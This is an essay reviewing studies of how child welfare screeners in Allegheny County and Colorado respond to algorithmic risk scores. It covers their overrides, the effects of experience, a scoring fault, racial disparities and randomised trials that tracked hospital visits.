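The method is appealing partly because it is fast. Allegheny County receives roughly 500 GPS referrals a year for each screener position, or about two per working day, so even twenty practice cases would match about two weeks of work. A new screener could see a wide range of referrals before taking a real call. But a change that appears over a short run of cases may fade by the following month. It may also be only the start of a longer change, and screeners could respond to the score differently after years of work.

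The experiment's low stakes probably affect the result more than its short duration does. A participant who closes a high-scoring referral in an exercise puts no child in danger. At the hotline, the same decision might precede a child's death, and under the High-Risk Protocol a supervisor has to record the reasons for it. Fear of these consequences could make a real screener follow high scores that the same person would have overridden in the exercise. It might equally lead screeners to override low scores more often, because investigating feels safer than closing a case. Real screeners also have to persuade a supervisor and have a limited number of investigators to send, and participants learn little about either constraint by practicing on separate cases.

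In 2022 Kawakami and colleagues wrote that they did not plan to fully develop or deploy training for the AFST, and that they expected the work to reveal a need for fundamentally different tools. They were interested in the AFST because staff had used it for more than half a decade, which gave them a rare chance to find out what workers wanted to learn. They also hoped to see whether the lessons applied to other work, such as content moderation. Since then Kawakami has published mainly on how public agencies decide whether to adopt AI and on how to measure its effects. None of the later titles on a publication list from early 2026 suggests a repeat of the practice experiment.

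## What screeners know about a case that the model does not

The novices in the practice experiment could compare the model's prediction with a written narrative. A working screener can also question the caller, phone back if something is missing, and open an old file to see what it was about, while the model receives the same history as counts and categories. This extra knowledge can be a good reason to depart from a score, but it can also seem like one when it isn't, and screeners seldom find out whether their reason was good.

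### A high score from old records and a low score from a thin file

Suppose a school attendance officer reports that a fifteen-year-old has missed twelve days this term, and the AFST gives the referral a score of 17. The file lists nine earlier referrals, a jail record for the father and a course of drug treatment for the mother.

The screener starts with the allegation that the fifteen-year-old is missing school, which is a problem but not an immediate danger. The caller has attendance records and no quarrel with the family. The screener then reads the earlier referrals and finds that seven of the nine date from a custody dispute eight years ago, when each parent kept reporting the other, and that investigators confirmed none of them. The father left jail ten years ago and has not seen the child since the dispute. The mother finished treatment and has stayed well. Most of what raised the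 score happened long ago or concerns someone outside the home, so the screener recommends closing the referral.

Suppose a paramedic reports finding a mother unconscious from an overdose this afternoon, with her two-year-old alone in the next room. The risk score is only 4. The family moved from Ohio last month, so the county has few records about them, and the tool doesn't use the details of the call. The screener knows the paramedic saw the scene first-hand, decides that the lack of records explains the low score, and recommends an investigation.

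The second decision is easy to defend on grounds of immediate safety, whatever the chance of removal. The first is harder to defend because it assumes that an old custody dispute makes the family less risky than its score implies. In an invented example, courts later remove a child in 30 of 100 referrals that score 17, and 40 of the 100 involve families whose history is mostly a custody dispute. If 4 of those 40 end in removal, a screener who spots the dispute can correctly lower the estimated risk from 30 percent to 10. If 12 of them do, the risk is 30 percent with or without the dispute, so knowing about it doesn't improve the estimate. Reading the file feels equally informative in both cases, so the screener would need the outcomes of many such families to know which one is real.

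### What staff in Allegheny County said about their overrides

Within months of the tool's launch, some screeners doubted its assessments of individual families. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates, includes a survey that 18 screeners answered in spring 2017. Of these, 72 percent said a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said this happened a moderate amount of the time. Half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. The doubters were concerned that it could not account for a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

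The screeners' own information had faults too. Some told the evaluators that county databases held outdated details, such as a family's old address. They also found it much easier to get what they needed from mandated reporters (people legally required to report, such as teachers) than from other callers.

When the tool had been in use for about five years, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. Staff said they decided whether to override the tool mainly from the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which the caller made it. In one case, they overrode a score that seemed high because the file included a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no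 contact with the child. In another, they investigated a low-scoring referral because of what the caller said about a visiting relative, whose presence the tool could not take into account.

Staff overrode several scores because of how they interpreted old records. They described "retaliation reports", in which feuding parents repeatedly report each other and the number of referrals raises the score. A supervisor objected to high scores for truant teenagers whose families had used many public programmes. One worker quoted by Cheng and colleagues thought that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", and checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs.

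These accounts make it plausible that staff catch some faulty scores by checking them against facts the model doesn't use, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested from county records. They don't show how often the staff's corrections were right. Screeners can also add moral judgement to a case as well as information. One screener found the score most useful for reports of things like a dirty house, where the screener's own reaction might be more a moral judgement than an assessment of danger.

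### Learning the model by guessing

The county told staff little about how the model worked because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. All the screeners in the 2017 survey felt adequately prepared to use the tool. Yet most of the staff Kawakami and colleagues met knew very little about what went into the tool, although many had used it for years.

Screeners had worked out what they could about the model for themselves. They bet informally on what a score would be before running the tool, and discussed surprising scores across an open office. Some ran the same referral with and without a particular relative and compared the results. Kawakami and colleagues checked staff's beliefs about the model against its published weights.

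| What many staff believed | What the second version of the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals raise the score | Earlier referrals did raise it |
| More contact with public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare benefits no longer counted |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raised it, but more children lowered it |
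| Younger alleged victims raise the score | They generally did |

This is a respectable result for guesswork, but the mistakes could affect decisions. Vaithianathan and colleagues dropped welfare benefits from the second version of the model. A supervisor who still thought that benefits drove the score could dismiss a high one as a penalty for being poor, when something else had raised it. Other predictors may still be related to poverty, so the suspicion had some basis. One worker told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to an old truancy referral and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and experiences like this led some staff to distrust the tool altogether.

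The guessing game gives screeners quick feedback, but only about the score, so they could play it for a year without learning whether any override was a good decision.

### Agreeing under pressure

Hotline staff sometimes followed the score for reasons that had little to do with the model or the family. They knew that the county's analysts discussed at monthly meetings how often workers overrode "mandatory" screen-ins. Nobody could name an acceptable rate, but some felt they had exceeded it in certain months, and some said they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgement. Staff also found it tedious to explain formal overrides in writing. When they used the explanation to point out a possible fault in the tool, they tended to get a reply explaining why the score was right.

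Screeners also faced pressure from investigators, who complained about being sent to homes for no good reason. One supervisor closed a referral that scored 13 partly to spare investigators the work.

Screeners may not notice how much the score influences them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from recommending that a referral be closed to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score, saying "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory threshold. This is only one case, but it is a reason to be careful with workers' reports of their own independence.

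### What staff wanted from a better tool

During the same visits, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked 12 of the workers to react to ten ideas for changing the tool. All eight who discussed adding or removing inputs thought it would help. They wanted to exclude data on dead relatives and people with no part in the child's life, along with very old records. A supervisor asked how to weigh a father's jail term ten years ago against his being "a productive citizen" now.

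Some workers also proposed, as safeguards, that supervisors see both the original and the adjusted score and that whoever made the change write down why. People who only wanted to get rid of an inconvenient score would have little reason to suggest that. But when the researchers offered to show which factors had influenced a score, the idea appealed partly because the list would help workers justify disagreeing with the score.

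One screener described a child with a low risk score who had serious behavioural health problems but had received all their treatment in another county. Staff eventually screened the referral in. This is one of the strongest cases for an override in the interviews, because the screener knew about the child's problems and why the model lacked that information.

Other objections were to statistical prediction itself. Six of nine workers thought that seeing the outcomes of similar past cases would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor rejected the idea, saying, "I'm not dealing with your neighbor." Taken literally, this would also rule out using the supervisor's own experience, which consists of other families' cases. Workers also doubted that the software would pick cases that were similar in the ways that mattered, a milder objection that is easier to accept.

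Four of the six workers who were asked expected feedback on their past decisions to be at least somewhat helpful. One of the others already kept a list of memorable cases and sometimes looked up the outcomes, but said they did not influence later decisions because so much besides the screening decision could affect what happened to a child. A supervisor suggested counting only removals and new referrals within 90 days, since a child who enters care a year later might do so because a parent has died.

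### Trust and intuition in a Colorado county

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied screeners in Larimer County, Colorado, as the county was introducing a similar removal score. One co-author, Rhema Vaithianathan, led the development of the AFST. Three teams, totaling nineteen social workers and supervisors, each discussed seven to nine real past referrals with a score in front of them. The teams tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their intuition. When asked whether one score had made them reconsider, a team replied that they were only surprised it was so low. Another team went back to the family's history after seeing an unexpectedly high score.

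In a later online study, 13 screeners read seven case descriptions each, with a score and a display of the factors behind it. The researchers asked what had made them trust the model more or less. Screeners who trusted it at least moderately most often said that the score agreed with their own intuition, a reason given 10 times. Among the much smaller number who trusted it little or not at all, three answers mentioned a clash with intuition and three mentioned an important fact missing from the model.

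The screeners said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 15.6 percent of their case analyses, compared with 46.4 percent for 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience. Experience in child welfare may explain the difference, but people who work with data may also find a model easier to trust. The comparison is also limited because the researchers paired real narratives with artificially generated records to protect privacy. Some scores may have looked wrong because they did not belong to the family in the narrative.

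### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, by Martin Eiermann and colleagues (2026), uses verbatim transcripts of working meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers review referrals together. The transcripts don't depend on memory, as interviews do, and the decisions have consequences, unlike those in simulated cases. In a randomised trial, some teams could see a removal score from 1 to 20. The county recorded 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable, covering 207 referrals.

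A team first looked up the family's history, then read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score were told to open it only after reaching an initial assessment. The model used 460 predictors from child welfare and public benefits records. It used nothing from the new report and, unlike the AFST, did not use the parents' criminal records. Research assistants timed each stage. The researchers sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes twice, independently, and then resolved the differences.

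Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral and paid little attention to middling scores. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team could have chosen a percentage above which it would investigate, but Eiermann and colleagues found no discussion of these figures.

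High and low scores got more attention. When one matched the team's view, the team noted the fact and moved on, and the researchers never saw caseworkers question a score that agreed with them. When it did not match, caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They gave three kinds of reason:

- **Too much weight on history.** One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the concerns on file "are from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a caseworker thought the score was low because it could not reflect a recent divorce that might have set off the parents' drinking.
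- **Too much weight on particular risk factors.** Caseworkers suspected that any mention of alcohol inflated the score, whereas they themselves wanted to know whether a parent was driving the child while drunk.
- **Missing context.** Teams justified four decisions to close referrals by noting that the family was already seeing social workers or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, the allegations on file concerned a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

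Only two decisions changed because of a high score. One team had planned to close an unclear report of physical abuse, but took the uncertainty about the child's cuts more seriously after seeing a score of 16. Another team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and, instead of simply closing it, asked the colleagues handling an existing referral to look into the new concerns. These two decisions should be compared with the number of referrals where a team saw a score it disagreed with, which was much smaller than 207.

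The researchers also tested whether teams investigated higher-scoring referrals more often, and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04). They took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed minds. The estimate is imprecise, and at the upper end of its 95 percent interval, a referral scoring 15 would have about 1.8 times the odds of investigation of one scoring 5. The lack of a clear association is still surprising, because teams that ignored the score would normally agree with it to some extent if they gave similar weight to the same history, as Allegheny's screeners did before they had a score. The Douglas County teams' decisions seem to have depended largely on things the model did not measure, which could have been important facts in the new reports or the teams' own inconsistency. The study did not follow the children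 to find out which.

### Added information or rationalisation

Kawakami and colleagues say that workers use what they know about a case to calibrate their reliance on a score. Eiermann and colleagues, who observed much the same behaviour, say that workers rationalise the difference between the score and their own decision. The two descriptions are compatible up to a point, because deciding about a family and dismissing a score are separate steps. The Douglas County teams discussed the report before they opened the score, so they cannot have invented the reasons for their decision in order to dismiss the score. Afterwards, they explained why they thought the score was wrong.

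Rationalisation looks most likely in that account. Some of it was mistaken about the tool. One caseworker expected the parents' criminal history to produce a high score, although the model did not use it. Stronger evidence is that teams scrutinised scores more when they disagreed with them. With 12 minutes for each referral, it is natural to move on when a score matches the team's own view. But a family with no records can get a 2 because the model has little data on them, and a team that understood this would discount a 2 as readily as a 19, even when it agreed with the 2. Teams sometimes mentioned missing history, but as an explanation for a score lower than they had expected.

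The argument that screeners add information depends on specific facts, such as the father in jail, the visiting relative and the treatment in another county. Anyone could check these facts, and each is relevant to the child's safety or to information the model lacks. "It's the old history" is a much weaker reason because it applies to nearly every high score.

Practice should have different effects under the two readings. If screeners add information, they should learn from experience what the model already uses, and a growing share of their overrides should involve referrals where the model lacks an important fact. They should also begin to doubt some scores that agree with their own judgment. The total number of overrides could rise or fall. If screeners mainly rationalise, practice should make their explanations quicker and more polished, but their overrides should still depend on how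 far the score is from their first impression, and would change only if those first impressions changed.

There is some evidence of the learning that the first reading requires. Allegheny's staff learned to predict scores fairly well, and one screener said that with use "you kind of pick up why it will go a certain way". The Colorado transcripts can't show whether this learning changes decisions, because they come from the tool's early period and the researchers could not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next.

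In the most direct testimony about change, workers in Allegheny County said they believed they now disagreed with the tool less than they once had. They had grown used to it, had given up hope that their objections would improve it, and thought that management might look down on disagreement. If they were right, county records would show agreement rising with experience even though the workers' opinion of the score had not improved.

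## Whether experienced screeners in Allegheny County follow the score less

Allegheny County's records include the score, the decision and a code for the screener on each referral, so researchers can compare what workers remember about their habits with what they did. Researchers have used these records to study how staff responded when the software displayed a wrong score, and whether long-serving screeners respond to the score differently from newer ones. In the online experiment, novices came to resemble experienced workers with practice. If years on the job have the same effect, long-serving staff should override the score on different referrals than newcomers do, and perhaps catch more of its mistakes.

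### A fault that displayed wrong scores

For more than a year after the AFST's launch, screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores. The software looked up each family's records when the screener ran the tool, and some of these look-ups wrongly returned zero. A father who had been in jail three times could appear never to have been there. Most of the incorrect scores were too low, and the average score shown to screeners was about one point lower than it would have been with correct records.

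Accounts differ on how long this lasted. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, date the repair to February 2019, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017. (The two Chengs are different people.)

The fault created a natural experiment, an accident that can partly substitute for a planned trial. Nobody could ethically have shown hotline staff false scores on purpose. Suppose two referrals both show a score of 12, but one should have been a 17. The screener doesn't know the score is wrong, but can still find the correct records in the county's databases. Screeners who rely only on the score will treat the two referrals alike, while those who also read the records should be more likely to investigate the one that should have been a 17.

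De-Arteaga and colleagues applied this comparison to county data through December 2017. They excluded referrals that staff had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802 referrals. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the others. Staff also resisted some scores that were too high, screening in 66 percent of the referrals displayed as "mandatory" screen-ins but only 57 percent of those given that label by mistake.

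The outcomes of later investigations gave these decisions some support. When staff screened in a referral with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators accepted the family for services more than half the time if that score was too low, and 15 percent of the time otherwise. The investigators had not seen the score, but they could see much of the same family history.

Some of this was probably not error detection. The fault could erase only existing records, so families whose scores were too low probably had longer histories than other families with the same displayed score. A screener who read the file as in 2015 and ignored the score would also have investigated them more often. Cheng and Chouldechova found that a score that was too low was associated with a 27 percentage point higher chance of screening in, but the difference fell to 12 points once they allowed for the month, the supervisor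 and the details of the referral. A score that was too high lowered the chance by less than 4 points. They suggest that staff may find scores that are too high harder to spot, or may worry more about missing a child in danger than about a needless investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when the corrected score called for a "mandatory" screen-in, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score they had seen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the label made no difference to these referrals, it is hard to see how it caused the 13-point rise in investigations of such cases when the tool arrived. The scoring error may have affected families whom staff would have investigated anyway. The rise also coincided with other changes in the county. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, screeners began to complete a risk and safety rating for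 each referral and recommend a decision, where previously they had mainly gathered information for the supervisor.

### Senior, junior and temporary staff

Most of the staff who coped with the wrong scores in the first months had learned the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners hired later would cope as well. Cheng and Chouldechova studied this question using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019 that staff could either investigate or close.

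The 76 screeners fell into three groups. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and another 300 after it. Junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. Everyone else counted as temporary. The groups faced similar scores, averaging 13.3 for seniors and 13.0 for the other two, but seniors sent more referrals to investigation at every score.

The researchers measured how closely each group's decisions followed the score by estimating how much the chance that a referral was screened in rose with each extra point. They compared referrals with similar allegations, similar numbers and ages of people and the same kind of reporter, and adjusted for the month and the supervisor. The last two columns below are derived from their estimates.

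| Group | Screeners | Share of referrals | Rise in screen-in chance per score point | Screen-in chance compared with seniors, score of 5 | Same, score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 11 | 41% | 0.8 points | – | – |
| Junior | 16 | 34% | 1.1 points | 8 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Temporary | 49 | 25% | 0.7 points | 4 points lower | 5 points lower |

A junior screener's chance of screening in a referral differs by about 21 percentage points between otherwise similar referrals at the two ends of the scale, and a senior's differs by about 15. By this measure, seniors follow the score less. The difference is modest and based on only 27 people. Its standard error is a little under half its size, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size is very uncertain.

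When following the score is measured as agreement with a cut-off, the difference between senior and junior screeners depends on the score. Investigating overrides the tool at a score of 5 but agrees with it at 20, and seniors investigate more often than juniors at both scores. Among "mandatory" referrals with a correct score, the final decision was to investigate about 11 percentage points more often when a senior had handled the call, though the standard error of 5.5 points makes this gap only borderline significant. Seniors therefore seem to have been involved in fewer formal overrides than juniors. A general readiness to investigate explains more of their behavior than resistance to the tool does.

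The temporary staff also complicate the link between experience and following the score. They used the tool least, yet their decisions followed the score about as loosely as the seniors' did, and significantly more loosely than the juniors'. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that people may use a score less either because they trust their own judgment or because they rarely encounter it. Their definition of the groups may also have classed some experienced people as temporary. A screener with ten years in the job who left soon after the tool's launch would have handled too few referrals with it to count as senior.

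### No sign that experience helps with wrong scores

Senior screeners' response to scores that were too low was statistically indistinguishable from that of juniors and temporary staff, even though seniors had practiced reading family records without a score and should have been the best at noticing when one didn't fit the file. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the groups on 12,981 referrals from before August 2018 that did not carry the "mandatory" label. When the displayed score was too low, the chance of screening in rose by 13.8 percentage points for seniors, 14.8 for juniors and 14.0 for temporary staff. None of the groups clearly adjusted for scores that were too high.

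This partly answers the worry about new hires. The junior screeners in these data had been screening for at most two years and had never done the job without the tool, yet they compensated for low scores as much as their more experienced colleagues did. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points, but they show that screeners without long experience could also compensate.

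The evidence from "mandatory" referrals is less certain. When the displayed score was too high, the county screened in senior screeners' referrals about 5 percentage points less often than when it was correct, and there was no such drop for the other groups. The researchers suggest that senior screeners may make a better case to the supervisor. But there were only 1,494 mandatory referrals in all, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

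"Correct" here means only that the score matched what the model would have produced from the right records. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of maltreatment and do not say whose decisions were better.

### Why the gap between seniors and juniors is not an effect of practice

The seniority study compares different screeners, who could differ in several ways besides how much practice they have had. A study of practice would follow the same screener from the first hundred scores to the thousandth.

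Turnover is one possible explanation. To count as a senior, a screener had to be working at the hotline before August 2016 and stay long enough to handle 300 more referrals. Screeners who found the work unbearable or hated the new software could have left before reaching that number. If those who stay for years tend to be cautious, seniors would send more referrals to investigation even if nobody's habits had changed.

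Experienced screeners may also receive different calls. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give experienced screeners more complex cases. Similar average scores do little to rule out a difference, because the score omits much of what makes a call complex. Shifts could also affect which calls a screener gets. A screener who works nights may hear more often from police officers and less often from teachers, and the researchers could not observe a caller's tone or what was happening in the background. If experienced screeners received more worrying calls because of supervisors' decisions or the rota, they would be right to screen in more of them.

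The seniors' extra years of experience came before the launch, so they had used the tool for no more than about three years, and some juniors had used it for nearly as long. The gap between the two groups may reflect knowledge of child welfare work, which could lead screeners to follow a score less, while time spent with the score leads them to follow it more. Cheng and Chouldechova recommend measuring the two kinds of experience separately for this reason. Hornby Zeller Associates found that before the launch, screeners often gave their opinion but the supervisor decided, so even the seniors' earlier experience was not quite practice at making screening decisions.

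The fault is another complication because seniors learned to use the tool while it was producing some odd scores. A junior who arrived in March 2019 would have seen only repaired scores. If the odd scores left a lasting distrust, seniors would follow the score less because of what they saw in 2017, and new screeners would not become like them with experience.

### Change over time

The records contain signs that screeners' decisions came to agree more closely with the score from year to year. Cheng and Chouldechova ran similar calculations for the period of the fault and for the months after the repair, using referrals about Black and white children. Their results allow a rough comparison, before and after the repair, of how much the chance of screening in rose with each extra point on the displayed score.

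| Rise in screen-in chance per score point | Dec 2016 to July 2018 | Same period, allowing for scores that were too high or low | Feb to Dec 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All referrals, no other adjustments | 1.6 points | 2.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Similar referrals, same month and supervisor | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |

Decisions followed the displayed score much more closely in 2019. In the first row, the repair explains nearly all of the change, since a score that leaves out half a family's history will match decisions less well. In the second row, the repair explains about half of the change. The rest could come from greater familiarity with the tool, from the new model versions in use by then, which predicted only removal, or from the arrival of staff who had never worked without a score.

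The same shift may explain part of the seniority gap. Juniors joined at various dates after the launch, so more of their referrals probably came from the later period, when everybody's decisions followed the score more closely. The seniority analysis adjusts for months with more or fewer investigations, but not for months when decisions followed the score more closely. If 55 percent of the juniors' referrals and 30 percent of the seniors' came after the repair, the figures in the second row imply that this alone would make the juniors' decisions appear to rise by roughly 0.3 points more per score point, the whole difference between the two groups. The real shares may be closer together, but even a fairly small imbalance would account for some of the gap.

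For formal overrides, the published figures are hard to string together into a trend.

| Study | Period | What it counts | Share screened out |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Aug 2016 to Dec 2017 | Cases displayed as "mandatory" | 34% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Aug 2016 to Dec 2017 | Cases that should have been "mandatory" | 29% |
| Cheng and Chouldechova | Dec 2016 to July 2018 | Referrals displayed as "mandatory" | 37% |
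| Cheng and colleagues | Aug 2016 to May 2018 | Children with the "mandatory" label | 21% |

The periods overlap heavily, so these differences come more from how cases were counted than from changes over time. Cheng and colleagues count children, which gives large families more weight, and they treat every child as screened in unless staff had recorded a screen-out. De-Arteaga and colleagues plot monthly screen-in rates for cases that should have been "mandatory". The rate jumped in the month of the launch and stayed higher until their data ended. Staff as a whole did not drift back toward their old treatment of these cases in the first year and a half, although individual screeners could have moved in opposite directions without changing the average.

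The county's staff surveys don't show whether experienced screeners follow the score less. Hornby Zeller Associates carried them out in September 2016 and spring 2017, when nobody had used the tool for more than several months. In the second survey, full-time screeners were slightly less likely than part-time ones to express confidence in the score. Greater exposure to the score might have lowered their confidence, but with 18 respondents the difference could come from one or two people.

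### Whether screeners became more alike

The county hoped that a common score would make screeners more consistent with one another. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, tested this on the 11 screeners who had handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the launch. These are probably the same screeners Cheng and Chouldechova call senior, since the two studies use similar rules and arrive at the same number.

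The evaluators compared how much the screeners differed on three rates: the share of children they screened in, how often those children's families went on to receive services or a prompt new referral, and how often the children they screened out had no new referral for two months. The differences did not change significantly on any of the three. The evaluators warn that with 11 screeners, the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

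Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results by screener are more useful here than their conclusion about consistency, because they cover the same people before and after the launch. After adjusting for the mix of cases, 7 of the 11 screened in a larger share of children than before, 4 of them significantly so. The other 4 screened in a smaller share, none significantly. Over the same period, the share of children screened in across the county fell from 48 to 46 percent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also found that, after the launch, these 11 screened in a substantially larger share than their colleagues did, though the two groups were similar on most other measures. Part of the senior screeners' readiness to investigate may therefore have developed after the tool arrived. The score could have caused this, but an equally plausible cause is their new duty to recommend a decision instead of passing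 facts to a supervisor.

Another finding from the evaluation is only weak evidence that staff lost interest in the score. The share of screened-in children whose families needed further action, or came back with a new referral within two months, rose by about 10 percentage points at the launch and then fell by about half a point a month. But the share had already been falling before the launch, and the evaluators could not statistically distinguish the later decline from the earlier one. The measure also depends on investigators' decisions to open cases, so it could fall even if screeners used the score exactly as before.

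### Racial disparities: two comparisons with different baselines

If screeners depart from the score, the effect on Black and white families depends partly on which referrals they treat differently. Two studies of Allegheny County start from different baselines, so they can both be right even though their conclusions appear to conflict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the racial disparity in the algorithm's recommendations. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in the 2026 journal version of their study, conclude that the algorithm reduced the disparity in workers' decisions.

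Cheng and colleagues compared workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of screening in every child who scores 15 or more, with no human judgment. That policy would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points. The contrast looks large partly because a cut-off of 15 gives the policy nearly its widest gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but the workers' gap was smaller than the policy's at every cut-off in that range.

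Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 referrals from 2010 to September 2019 to compare screening before and after the tool's launch. Before the launch, staff were 10.9 points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving white children but no Black children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points.

| Comparison | Baseline gap | Gap with staff using the tool |
|---|---|---|
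| Cheng and colleagues: tool alone against staff with the tool | 20 points | 9 points |
| Cheng and colleagues: staff before the launch against staff with the tool | 11 points | 9 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues: staff before the launch against staff with the tool | 11 points | About 8 points |

The last two rows agree fairly well, even though one study counts children over about three years and the other counts referrals over nearly ten. The before-and-after comparison is the relevant one for judging the county's decision to introduce the tool, because the county never proposed to make decisions by the score alone. The comparison with the tool alone matters to anyone who fears that a future administration might do so.

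The drop from 20 points to 9 is weaker evidence about workers' judgment than it seems. Workers disagreed with the imaginary policy on about 36 percent of children. Someone who tossed a coin for 72 of every 100 children and followed the tool for the rest would disagree with it just as often and shrink the gap from 20 points to less than 6. Any departure from the score that has little to do with race reduces a racial disparity in the score. In interviews, some workers said they deliberately allowed for biased reporting and others said they paid no attention to race, and the figures are compatible with both.

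Anything else that changed for Black and white families around August 2016 could also affect the before-and-after comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for diverging trends before the launch and found no consistent one. They also found the largest reduction, 6 points, among referrals scoring 18 to 20. Screening in is usually the default for those scores, so the tool should have had the most influence there if it caused the reduction. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the AFST for the county.

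They also found that among 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 referrals in each period, the racial gap varied much less from one screener to another after the launch. This seems to conflict with the 2019 finding on consistency, but the two studies measured different things, and 20 referrals is a very small sample. For a screener with ten referrals from each group, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 22 points, so some of the extreme gaps from before the launch may have been noise.

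Experience does not seem to affect how screeners treat race. Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference between senior, junior and temporary staff, either during the fault or after its repair. Among referrals with the same displayed score in 2019, the screen-in rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for those involving Black children. The gap fell to less than one point after the researchers controlled for the month, supervisor, allegations and other details. The system could still be biased, since the allegations come from callers who may be quicker to report a Black family.

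The yearly pattern that Rittenhouse and colleagues found is the most suggestive result on practice. The overall racial gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and then widened again, while the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Staff may have returned to old habits where they were free to, while the default prevented this for the highest scores. But staff may instead have followed the score more closely by 2019, as the seniority data indicate. That could also have widened the gap, because the tool alone would have produced a wider gap than the staff did. Telling these explanations apart would require following individual screeners through those years, and the yearly figures combine everyone working at the hotline.

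## Field trials that showed the score to screening teams at random

Allegheny County's records show what screeners decided when they saw a score, but not what they would have decided that week without one. Two trials in Colorado allowed that comparison by withholding the score from some referrals at random. In one of them, researchers also tracked the children's later hospital visits, a measure of harm that depends much less on caseworkers' and judges' decisions than removal from the home does.

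### How the hospital-records trial worked

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills describe a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in an unnamed county, one of Colorado's largest. Social workers in the county screened most referrals in groups. Three or four teams met each weekday morning. Each team had about six members from a pool of roughly 170, and the membership changed from day to day. A team heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the family's history and talked until everyone agreed on a response. The teams sent about 30 percent of children for investigation.

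The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, like the AFST's. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with child welfare, which workers could look up themselves, and used nothing from the new call. The workers knew this, and their training included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate by law whatever the score. They therefore understood from the start what the model left out better than many Allegheny staff did after years of using theirs.

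When a household first appeared in the trial, the software randomly assigned it to have a score or not, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The supervisor usually opened the tool after the team heard the allegation. It displayed either the children's scores, with the highest most prominent, or no score. Nobody had to use the tool, but the teams' notes record a score for at least 73 percent of the children who had one available. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals and counts each child once, at the child's first referral in the trial.

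A coding error overwrote the random assignments of some families, so Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children. The attempted repair made larger sibling groups with no recorded mother more likely to get a score, so the analysis compares such children only with others from groups of the same size. After these corrections, the treatment and control groups had similar histories and earlier hospital use.

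### The same number of investigations, but fewer hospital visits

Teams investigated about as many children when they could see the score as when they could not, and seeing it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. In both groups, they investigated nearly the same share of children at every score level. This is less surprising given that state law requires an investigation for some allegations and rules it out for others, and that the agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year.

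Children whose screening teams could see the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that researchers link to maltreatment. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds into a "harm index": urgent visits, injuries, preventable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, diagnoses of maltreatment, and injuries from assault or self-harm. They started counting visits 30 days after the referral so that the index would not count medical checks prompted by the agency as harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 22.

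Injury visits fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. This estimate is less certain than the one for the whole index, with a 90 percent interval from almost no change to 6.5 fewer visits per 100 children. All six kinds of visit became less common, though none of the declines is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

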